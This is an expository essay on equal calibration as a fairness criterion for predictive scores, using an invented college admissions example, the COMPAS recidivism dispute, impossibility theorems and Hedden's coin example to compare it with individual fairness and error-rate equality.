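# Equal calibration across groups and the fairness considerations it shares with unadjusted individual fairness

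## Scores, outcomes and the dispute between group and individual fairness

Equal calibration is a fairness test for scores that predict what people will do. A score meets it when, among people with the same score, the predicted outcome occurs equally often in every group. For example, women and men who score 0.7 for repaying a loan must repay at the same rate. Most research on algorithmic fairness, which examines decisions based on statistical predictions, treats equal calibration as a measure of group fairness. It sets group fairness against individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Reuben Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) disputes that opposition and pairs equal calibration with one version of individual fairness.

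### The parts of a prediction

A bank lends to applicants it expects will repay, and a judge may consult a risk score before releasing a defendant to await trial. Both decisions give people a benefit or a burden based on a prediction. The prediction usually comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases, called a predictor. It gives each person a score between 0 and 1, which users read as the chance of the predicted outcome.

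The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score of 0.7 for reoffending, which may be accurate if seven in ten people with that score reoffend, even though a particular one of them does not. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the best possible score as a kind of lookup table that lists how often the outcome occurs among people with each combination of recorded features. A score therefore depends on which features someone chose to record. Person 1 can score above person 2 on one set of features and below on another, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out, and neither ranking is necessarily wrong.

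Using a score to make decisions requires a threshold, the cut-off between favourable and unfavourable decisions. People above the threshold get the favourable decision if the score predicts something good, such as repayment, and people below it do if the score predicts something bad, such as rearrest. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly favourable and wrongly unfavourable decisions are equally bad, the best threshold is one half, which produces the fewest mistakes. If wrongly favourable decisions are worse, the threshold for a repayment score should be higher. An institution with a fixed number of places has less choice, because its threshold is wherever the places run out.

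The recorded outcome is what happened according to the data, such as a student graduating, a borrower repaying or the police rearresting a defendant. It may differ from what the decision-maker wanted to know. Courts care about crime, for instance, but their data record arrests. Mitchell and colleagues note that a group whose members are more likely to be arrested after an offence will look more criminal in the data. They make a similar point about lending records that cover only formal banks and so miss the debts that immigrants repaid to informal lenders. Some outcomes are never recorded, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

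A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the recorded outcome. The relevant groups here are protected groups, which have historically suffered unjustified and systematic disadvantage. The grounds recognised in United States law include race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth. Most technical work compares two groups that differ on one such ground. This is a simplification, because a rule can harm black women in a way that comparing groups by race alone or by sex alone does not reveal.

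### A college with 80 places

A small invented example shows how these quantities differ. A college has 80 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Each applicant's record contains only an admissions test result, which falls in an upper or a lower band. In both groups, upper-band students have a 0.8 chance of graduating and lower-band students have a 0.4 chance. A predictor that uses the band therefore gives each applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.4. The score is group-blind because it does not use group membership.

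The upper band contains 20 members of A and 60 of B. If the college could admit everyone, it would expect 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4 = 48 graduates from A and 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 64 from B, so the base rates are 48% and 64%. But it has only 80 places and wants as many graduates as possible, so it admits all 80 upper-band applicants and expects 80 × 0.8 = 64 of them to graduate.

| | Group A | Group B |
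|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Upper band (score 0.8) | 20 | 60 |
| Lower band (score 0.4) | 80 | 40 |
| Base rate | 48% | 64% |
| Share admitted | 20% | 60% |
| Expected graduates among those admitted | 16 of 20 | 48 of 60 |

The table shows an outcome gap of 16 percentage points, which is the difference between the groups' base rates, and a decision gap of 40 points, which is the difference between the shares of each group that get the favourable decision. The decision gap is much larger because a threshold turns a moderate difference in applicants' chances into a total difference in decisions. Here it admits every upper-band applicant and no lower-band applicant, although a lower-band applicant is half as likely to graduate as an upper-band one.

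The two gaps can also change independently. If the college had 200 places, it could admit everyone, and the decision gap would disappear while the outcome gap stayed at 16 points. The outcome gap also depends on which students are counted. Among admitted students, the expected graduation rate is 80% in both groups, so a registrar who looked only at enrolled students would find no outcome gap.

Writers on fairness often use the word "disparity" for both unequal decisions and unequal outcomes. Binns, for example, uses "disparities in outcomes" to mean unequal decisions when explaining why supporters of group fairness distrust individual fairness, but unequal rates of loan repayment in a later example about a bank. This ambiguity can hide a disagreement or create the appearance of one. Someone may regard the 16-point gap in graduation as nobody's fault and still think that a college should not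 admit one group at three times the rate of the other. Someone else may attribute the graduation gap to years of worse schooling and still think that an admissions office is the wrong place to repair it.

### How group and individual fairness came to look like rivals

Group fairness requires that some statistic of the scores or decisions be equal across protected groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the ways that matter for the task be treated similarly, whatever their group.

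Definitions of group fairness can compare groups by the rate of favourable decisions, the rate of errors or the calibration of the scores. These measures can give different results, but all of them concern averages. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) points out that a guarantee about a rate across a population means little to any one member of it. Individual fairness applies to pairs of people and so gives each of them a stronger guarantee, but it requires deciding which people are alike, and there is seldom an agreed way to do so.

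The earliest formal fairness measures in machine learning date from the mid-2000s and compared groups. Researchers in what was then called "discrimination-aware data mining" checked for statistical parity, which holds when every group gets the favourable decision at the same rate. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that this was not enough. One of their examples is an employer who deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to build a case for turning the minority away later. The employer satisfies statistical parity, but they call the treatment of the better-qualified people who were passed over "blatantly unfair". They proposed comparing individuals instead, using a similarity metric that measures how alike two people are for the task and requiring that similar people get similar chances.

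They then asked when this requirement would also produce statistical parity. Their answer uses the earthmover distance between two groups, which is the smallest average distance, measured by the similarity metric, that members of one group must move for the group to match the other. Under mild conditions, the largest decision gap that similar treatment permits equals this distance. In the college, matching A to B means moving 40 of A's 100 applicants from the lower band to the upper. If the metric treats the two bands as wholly unlike, at distance 1, the earthmover distance is 0.4, and individual fairness allows a decision gap of at most 40 points, which is the college's gap.

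The two principles agree when the groups have similar records and can conflict when they do not. Suppose the college insisted on statistical parity and gave 40 places to each group. It would admit all 20 of A's upper-band applicants and 20 from A's lower band, while turning away 20 upper-band applicants from B who had stronger records than the lower-band applicants it admitted. Dwork and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed a compromise that keeps parity between the groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes the requirement of similar treatment between groups. They also mentioned correcting the metric itself to allow for potential that unequal resources had left undeveloped, a suggestion that Binns later treated as important.

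Other researchers mostly took up the compromise. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) named group fairness and individual fairness as two goals and built a learning method to pursue both. They measured group fairness by the difference between the groups' rates of favourable classification, and individual fairness by "consistency", which is how closely a person's classification matches those of the people with the most similar records. With separate measures, researchers could study how much of one kind of fairness an engineer must give up to improve the other. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes such an experiment on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. A procedure that pushes groups towards parity reduced individual fairness more when the groups were further apart at the start.

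Group and individual fairness are still usually presented as opposed. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, found that the number of papers dealing with both has risen steadily, and they call the two notions "often mathematically incompatible". Their argument starts with a finished set of scores that run higher in one group than in the other. If the scores are changed as little as possible until both groups have the same distribution, the change has to depend on group membership. At some score, two people who started with the same number will therefore end up with different ones only because they belong to different groups.

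The argument is sound, but it applies only to statistical parity, not to group fairness in general. Equal calibration is also a group measure, and the college's scores meet it without adjustment, since 0.8 and 0.4 are the graduation rates of the two bands in both A and B. Parity and similar treatment can also be compatible. A lottery among all 200 applicants would satisfy both by giving everyone a 40% chance, but the expected number of graduates would fall from 64 to about 45. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) makes the general point that compatibility is "rarely a concern" when nobody minds how useful the decisions are. The conflict arises only when an institution wants good predictions, someone demands equal rates, and the groups' records differ.

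Some authors doubt that the two notions conflict in principle. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), which sets out a common framework for fairness measures, treats them as complementary, although they appear to conflict. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces the disagreement to unstated beliefs about the world behind the measures. One belief is that a person's record is a reliable guide to the qualities that matter for the task. Another is that the groups are equal in those qualities and that bias causes the differences between their records.

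Binns applied this idea to the dispute between group and individual fairness measures, and argued that the real conflict is between views about where disparities come from. Each view can be expressed through either a group measure or an individual one. People who attribute disparities to personal choice can use equal calibration, or an individual fairness measure that takes records as they stand. Those who attribute them to unjust structures can use statistical parity, or an individual fairness measure that first corrects the records for group disadvantage.

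## What equal calibration requires

Equal calibration has a weaker and a stronger version. Let Y = 1 mean that a person has the recorded outcome, and let S be the person's score and G the person's group. The weaker version requires that the probability

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g)

be the same for every group g, whatever the score s. This is the chance that a member of group g with score s has the outcome. The stronger version adds that this chance must equal s, so that among people who score 0.7, 70% of each group have the outcome.

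The weaker version only compares groups with each other. Suppose the college exaggerated the scores, giving upper-band applicants 0.9 and lower-band applicants 0.2. The scores would still meet the weaker version, because in both groups 80% of the applicants with 0.9 and 40% of those with 0.2 would graduate. They would fail the stronger version, but the errors would be the same for A and B. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) therefore treats the stronger version as a fairness condition combined with an accuracy condition. The weaker version also suits tools whose scores are not probabilities, such as ranks from 1 to 10.

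The names of the two versions vary between papers. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) calls the weaker version "between-group calibration" and the stronger one "calibration within groups". *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) calls them "sufficiency" and "calibration". "Equal calibration", when used without qualification, means the weaker version.

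A score can be right for the population as a whole and meet neither version. Loi and Heitz imagine 100 people who score 0.8 for reoffending, 80 of whom do reoffend. If 81 of the 100 are men and all 80 reoffenders are men, then about 99% of the men reoffend and none of the 19 women do.

### Checking a score

Scores often take so many values that few people share the same one, so the usual check is to sort people into bins of similar scores, often ten of equal size, and compare the groups' outcome rates within each bin. Liu and colleagues plot these rates with 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a rate might vary by chance, and look for intervals that overlap.

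The college has only two scores, so it needs only two bins. If everyone enrolled, the expected results would be these:

| Score | Graduates from A | Graduates from B | Rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 of 20 | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 32 of 80 | 16 of 40 | 40% |

The scores meet both versions, but a real college would have trouble showing that they do. By chance, 14 or 18 of the 20 upper-band members of A might easily graduate, a rate of 70% or 90%. Hedden states the criterion in terms of expected frequencies for this reason. The college would also have no graduation data for the lower band, which it rejected.

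Wide bins can mislead too. If an auditor put both bands into a single bin, the college's 16-point outcome gap would look like miscalibration, even though it arises only because more of B's members have scores at the top of the bin.

A yes/no prediction is a score with two values, so equal calibration for such predictions is predictive parity: the outcome must be equally frequent in every group among people with a "yes", and also among people with a "no". The college's admissions decisions, read as predictions of graduation, satisfy predictive parity because everyone admitted has the same score, and so does everyone rejected. Most yes/no predictions combine many scores, and then predictive parity can fail even when nothing is wrong with the underlying scores.

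Hedden shows this with coins. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The labelled chance is the score, and the prediction is "heads" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins, and room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads. The scores are calibrated by construction, yet a prediction of heads is right for 9 of 12 people in room A and only 6 of 10 in room B.

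### The dispute over COMPAS

Equal calibration became a public issue through COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in several parts of the United States use when deciding on bail, sentencing or parole. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

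ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and scores above 4 as higher risk. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants and the rates calculated from those counts.

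| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives, as a share of those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negatives, as a share of those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrests among those with higher scores | 63% | 59% |
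| New arrests among those with low scores | 35% | 29% |

Both sides of the dispute can draw on the same eight counts. ProPublica objected to the error rates, because among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Northpointe, the tool's maker, defended it with figures like those in the last two rows, which group defendants by score and compare what happened next. The company, now called Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot in general have both equal error rates and equal calibration.

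*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) was the most detailed early check of calibration. It used ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants, with base rates of 52% and 39% respectively. In the low-risk band, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 56% and 53% in the medium band and 75% and 73% in the high band. Flores and colleagues also modelled the odds of a new arrest using score, age and sex, and then added race. At the same score, age and sex, the odds were about 9% higher for Black defendants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The odds rose with the score at almost the same rate for both races. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

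The word "roughly" is warranted because the failure to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none, and in every band the rate was somewhat higher for Black defendants. Part of the six-point gap in the low band may come from the band's width. ProPublica found that white defendants' scores clustered at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so Black defendants in the low band probably had higher scores than white defendants in the same band. Any real miscalibration favoured Black defendants, in the sense that the same score went with more recorded arrests for them than for white defendants.

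ProPublica, however, inferred from another test that the score worked differently for the two groups. It found that white defendants with high scores reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. Flores and colleagues replied that the evidence for a difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, even though the sample had more than 10,000 people and even trivial differences tend to meet that standard in a sample that large.

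The evidence is weaker for other outcomes and other groups. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, and 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants in its high band had a new arrest for violence. The general score also looks poorly calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

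All these percentages should be read with caution. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the rates of new arrest at each score, though it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's files, so their percentages are probably too high as well.

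### Measuring departures from equal calibration

No real score meets the criterion exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how far a score departs from it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, subtract one group's outcome rate from the other's at each score:

δ(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 0).

They then add up these gaps, weighting each by the share of people with that score times q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of those people in group 1. The factor q(1 − q) is largest where the two groups are equally represented and zero where only one is present.

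In ProPublica's counts, for example, the gap between Black and white defendants is 3.8 percentage points among those with higher scores and 6.1 points among those with low scores. The weights are about 0.10 and 0.13, so the total is 0.038 × 0.10 + 0.061 × 0.13, or about 0.012. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives an average gap of about 5 points.

A total near zero does not rule out gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A score could be too high for one group at the top of the scale and too low for it at the bottom, and the total might still be near zero. Detecting this requires looking at the separate gaps, or at the largest of them.

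### An old rule for exams and a by-product of training

Flores and colleagues took their method from educational testing. Liu and colleagues trace calibration as a fairness criterion to the same field, particularly to T. Anne Cleary's 1968 study of test scores and grades among Black and white students at integrated colleges. Cleary's rule compares the lines that relate test scores to later grades in each group. If the lines coincide, a given test score predicts the same grade in both groups. If one group's line is higher, a college that uses one line for everyone will predict grades that are too low for that group. Cleary's rule and equal calibration both check whether a score predicts the same outcome in each group, but Cleary's rule deals with average grades and straight lines, whereas equal calibration compares frequencies at every score.

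Machine-learning researchers took up the criterion decades later. Liu and colleagues showed that models often meet it after ordinary training, which fits a score to past cases to minimize its average error, with no fairness requirement. Many researchers had assumed that engineers would have to impose the criterion on their models.

Suppose the error is the squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is either 1 or 0. Suppose also that a tenth of the population belong to one group and share one score, which is 0.1 too low for them. Raising that score by 0.1 would reduce the average error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. If the average error is already close to the smallest possible, few such corrections can remain.

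Liu and colleagues turned this into a bound. The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the actual outcome rate among members of their group with the same score. It measures departures from the stronger version, and the same bound covers a corresponding gap for the weaker one. The excess error is the difference between the score's average error and that of the best possible score, which would use both people's records and their group membership. For squared error, they proved that

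calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error).

If the excess error is 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04, but if it is 0.01, the bound rises to 0.4, which guarantees very little. The bound is also weaker for minorities. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it is about 0.06 when the excess error is 0.0001.

A small excess error requires enough training data and a flexible enough model. The recorded features must also either reveal group membership fairly well or predict the outcome almost as well without group membership as with it. The college meets this last condition because the band contains everything relevant about an applicant's chances. If upper-band students graduated at a rate of 90% in A and 75% in B, no score based on the band alone could be equally calibrated, however much data the college had.

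Liu and colleagues tested their result on the Adult census records, predicting whether income was above $50,000, and on the Broward County data. Simple models came fairly close to equal calibration by race and by sex, even when they did not use those attributes.

So a developer who reports equal calibration may have done nothing for fairness beyond building an accurate model. The model doesn't even have to be accurate. If the college ignored test results and scored every member of A 0.48 and every member of B 0.64, the scores would meet the stronger version of equal calibration, because those are the groups' graduation rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that equal calibration is an adequate fairness standard only where we would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair.

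### Why a score should carry the same weight for everyone

The main argument for treating equal calibration as a matter of fairness is that a score is evidence about a person and, as Hedden argues, should have the same evidential value whichever group the person belongs to. Otherwise, someone who takes a score of 0.7 at face value will form a more accurate belief about members of one group than about members of another. Hedden thinks this "seems to amount to treating individuals differently" because of their group.

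Hedden also reaches equal calibration by elimination. In the coin example, nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, since the labels are the right evidence and the rooms are random. Yet the predictions violate ten other statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness, including statistical parity and equal error rates. Equal calibration is the only one of the eleven that the predictions in the example cannot violate. As Hedden recognises, this shows only that one example does not rule out calibration, so the case for it has to rest on evidential value.

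*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) shows how a score's evidential value affects decisions. In one example, a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who does not know this detains everyone with a score of 8 or more. Among defendants who score exactly 8, the chance of needless detention is 20% for a white defendant and 40% for a Black one. Long points out that the judge might as well have used accurate scores and openly set a lower threshold for Black defendants.

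The difference matters because the two thresholds imply different weights for mistakes. If correct decisions do no harm, a threshold of 80% makes sense when wrongly detaining someone is four times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. A threshold of 60% makes sense when it is only one and a half times as bad. The judge in Long's example therefore acts as if needless detention mattered less when the defendant is Black, without having decided that it does.

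This argument supports the weaker version of equal calibration. If a score exaggerated everyone's risk equally, the judge would detain too many people but would still apply the same standard to everyone. The argument also depends on the judge taking the scores at face value. A judge who knew about the miscalibration could correct for it, but only by reading the same score differently for Black and white defendants. Elzayn and Goldin mention this incentive to consider group membership as a further objection to miscalibrated scores.

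Long does not claim equal calibration is enough. A calibrated tool may make far more mistakes than necessary, or someone may have chosen it because it leaves a certain group worse off. Long also does not think one threshold is always right. Long sees many reasons to believe that detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. If it does, a higher threshold for them could be justified. A miscalibrated score might then produce the right decisions, but only by coincidence.

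Many writers shorten the argument to the claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once, so calibration by race alone does not determine what a score means for a particular person.

### Films, parole and hiring

Loi and Heitz doubt that equal calibration is a general requirement, and they offer two cases in support. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. Under the definition they adopt, wrongful discrimination requires, among other things, that the treatment leave members of a socially important group worse off than others.

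In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service that gives the chance that they will enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of enjoyment, so watching makes sense whenever p is above one half. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Ann makes the best choices, while Bob watches films he will probably dislike and misses others he would have enjoyed. Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination because men as a group end up worse off.

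Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but a man's true chance of enjoying a wrongly recommended film is about 0.1 and a woman's is about 0.4. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In the other case, a judge decides on parole. The judge starts with calibrated scores but labels prisoners "high risk" or "low risk" using different thresholds for men and women, chosen to make error rates equal. The labels are not equally calibrated, because men and women labelled "high risk" reoffend at different rates. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not have reoffended are equally likely to be kept in prison, so neither sex is worse off and Loi and Heitz find no discrimination.

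One might reply that the judge's scores are calibrated and only the labels fail. Loi and Heitz answer that the labels are what matter to the prisoners, because they decide who goes free. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Long's objection. A man and a woman with the same chance of reoffending can still receive different decisions because of their sex, even though nothing in the example suggests that needless imprisonment is worse for one of them. Loi and Heitz avoid this result by comparing average harm among prisoners who would not have reoffended, which assumes from the start that equal error rates are the test of fairness. Their film case is stronger, because Bob is disadvantaged on any reasonable way of counting.

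Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses an example from ordinary hiring. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past sexist discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified. So 84% of the approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of the approved women.

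Researchers usually look for bias in hiring with audit studies, sending out identical applications under male and female names. An audit of this committee would find no bias. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that the committee is unbiased, and that it would be odd for men to complain that its approval means more in their case. But if unequal calibration is not unfair in hiring, and sentencing does not differ from hiring in this respect, then unequal calibration cannot be unfair in sentencing either.

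Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences between hiring and sentencing and finds none convincing. A computer that reached the same verdicts as the committee would surely be no less fair. It also does not seem to matter that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit, or that courts belong to the state and most employers do not. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that unequal calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it results from a difference in base rates, but adds that this does not by itself justify adjusting risk scores, because courts also have to consider crime prevention and public trust.

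Hedden's coin example suggests a partial answer. The committee's verdicts are yes/no predictions, which can violate predictive parity even when the judgments behind them are calibrated. For example, the committee may privately think most of the approved women are borderline and most of the approved men are strong. But this answer fails if the committee has only evidence that is right nine times in ten. Across both sexes, 180 of its 260 favourable verdicts (69%) are correct. An employer who relied on that figure would be too optimistic about the women and too pessimistic about the men, and could correct the mistake only by taking sex into account.

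An audit study cannot detect this problem, because it tests whether changing a name changes the verdict and does not measure who could do the job. In the hiring case, therefore, the ideal that a committee should treat identical applications identically conflicts with the ideal that its approval should be equally good evidence for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen keeps the first and gives up the second when base rates differ. Hedden leans toward keeping the second. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30% of the time, Hedden would rather base the scores on the room than give up calibration.

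## Why a gap in outcomes does not count against an equally calibrated score

The college's scores average 0.48 in group A and 0.64 in group B, the same as the groups' graduation rates. If a score meets the stronger version of equal calibration, its average in each group must equal that group's base rate. A 16-point gap in graduation rates therefore requires a 16-point gap in average scores.

### Why the gap reappears

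Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, give a short proof. A group's base rate is the outcome rate at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score:

base rate of g = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) × P(S = s | G = g).

Under the stronger version, the outcome rate at score s is s itself. Putting s in place of the first factor gives

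base rate of g = Σ s × P(S = s | G = g),

and the right-hand side is the group's average score.

Better data cannot close this gap. If the college added essays and interviews to its records, the new scores might separate strong applicants from weak ones more sharply within each group. But as long as the scores were calibrated, the group averages would still be 0.48 and 0.64.

If two groups have different base rates, even the weaker version of equal calibration requires their scores to be distributed differently, though it does not determine their average scores. The outcome is equally frequent in both groups at every score, so if the same share of each group had each score, the groups would have the same base rate.

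Prediction errors do not cause the gap either. A predictor that knew the future would give a score of 1 to every applicant who would graduate and 0 to everyone else. A college that used these scores and had room for all the future graduates would admit 48 applicants from A and 64 from B. It would make no mistakes and would still miss statistical parity by 16 points. To reach parity, it would have to turn away 16 future graduates from B, admit 16 applicants from A who would not graduate, or do some of each. Hedden mentions this problem in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* when explaining why many writers reject statistical parity as a test of predictions. A perfect predictor would presumably not be unfair just because base rates differ.

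### Why error rates differ as well

Error-rate equality also conflicts with calibration, though it may seem a more modest demand than statistical parity because it compares only people who go on to do the same thing. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are the stronger version of equal calibration, the same average score in every group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in every group for people who do not. The result holds whether or not the score uses group membership.

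The college's scores fail both added conditions, and its admissions decisions have unequal error rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of applicants who would graduate | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Average score of applicants who would not | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Would graduate, but rejected | 32 of 48 (67%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| Would not graduate, but admitted | 4 of 52 (8%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

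On average, future graduates from A get the same score as applicants from B who would not graduate. This is grounds for a serious complaint, and telling A's rejected future graduates that the scores were calibrated would do little to console them.

The proof shows why calibration makes something like this unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of members who have the outcome, and x the average score of those who do not. The group's average score is (1 − p)x + py, which must equal p if the score is calibrated. Rearranging gives

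x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is about 0.92 for A and 1.78 for B. If x and y were the same in both groups, 0.92 × (1 − y) would have to equal 1.78 × (1 − y), which happens only when prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

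Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes/no predictions. Suppose the college wanted 80% of the people it admitted from each group to graduate, and also wanted to admit three-quarters of each group's future graduates. From A it would admit 36 of the 48 future graduates and 9 other applicants, since 36 is 80% of 45. From B it would admit 48 of the 64 and 12 others. But A has 52 applicants who would not graduate and B has only 36, so the false positive rates would be 9 in 52 (17%) and 12 in 36 (33%). The general formula is

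false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate),

where v is the share of "yes" predictions that come true. If v and the false negative rate are the same in two groups with different base rates, the false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives at all. This is why Chouldechova found unequal error rates in the COMPAS data at every cut-off, and not only at the one that ProPublica chose.

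*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict to every pair among statistical parity, error-rate equality and equal calibration, with each criterion applied to the whole range of scores. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy both parity and calibration. Only a perfect predictor can satisfy both calibration and error-rate equality. A score that satisfies both parity and error-rate equality carries no information about the outcome.

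Kleinberg and colleagues take their theorem to mean that almost any risk score can reasonably be accused of bias. Hedden concludes instead that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's example of labelled coins in two rooms is meant to show which criteria those are. Hedden calls the procedure perfectly fair, because the rooms play no part in the scores and no other method would predict better. Yet if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the rooms differ on all ten criteria other than equal calibration:

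| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| "Heads" predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| "Tails" predictions that are right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
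| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The differences arise because room A has clearer cases and room B has borderline ones. Unequal base rates cannot explain them, since both rooms have a base rate of 50%. A prediction of tails for a coin labelled 0.125 is wrong one time in eight, while a prediction of heads for a coin labelled 0.6 is wrong four times in ten. Everyone faces the same threshold, but the error rates also depend on how far each person's score is from it. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

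The example has no outcome gap, but there would be one if chance had put twenty coins labelled 0.4 in room B. The room's base rate would then be 40% and its average score 0.4. The people in room B would be unlucky, but they would have no grounds to complain about the scores.

Hedden argues that even if prizes and losses were attached to the coin predictions, the procedure would still not treat anyone worse because of their room. This is a reply to the objection that nothing is at stake in a guess about a coin. Hedden accepts that race and sex differ from rooms, because they are tied to a history of oppression and influence both people's records and their behaviour. But one fair procedure that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion.

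### Whether people are like coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that Hedden's example is the wrong kind of case. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a defendant's risk score has to rely on what other, similar people did, because we cannot release the same defendant a thousand times. The paper compares two methods that a car insurer could use to set a driver's premium. One uses only that driver's own history, while the other uses many people's records and shared characteristics such as age and sex. Under the second method, the driver could object to paying for other people's driving.

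This objection rests on the principle that we should treat people as individuals. Its defenders allow exceptions, such as a doctor in an emergency who uses group statistics to choose the treatment most likely to save a patient. On this view, predicting one person's behaviour from other people's records always needs a justification. Viganò and colleagues suggest that part of the justification might be that the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, which could make equal error rates a requirement. They argue that an example about coins cannot rule out this requirement, but they do not claim to have established it.

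Fleisher replies with a variation in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and we label each coin using the past tosses of other coins from its batch. Suppose also that society has decided to use these coins in a lottery to distribute a scarce resource. The labels now depend on data about other coins, but the procedure still seems fair. This does not fully answer the objection, since nobody thinks we owe it to coins to treat them as individuals.

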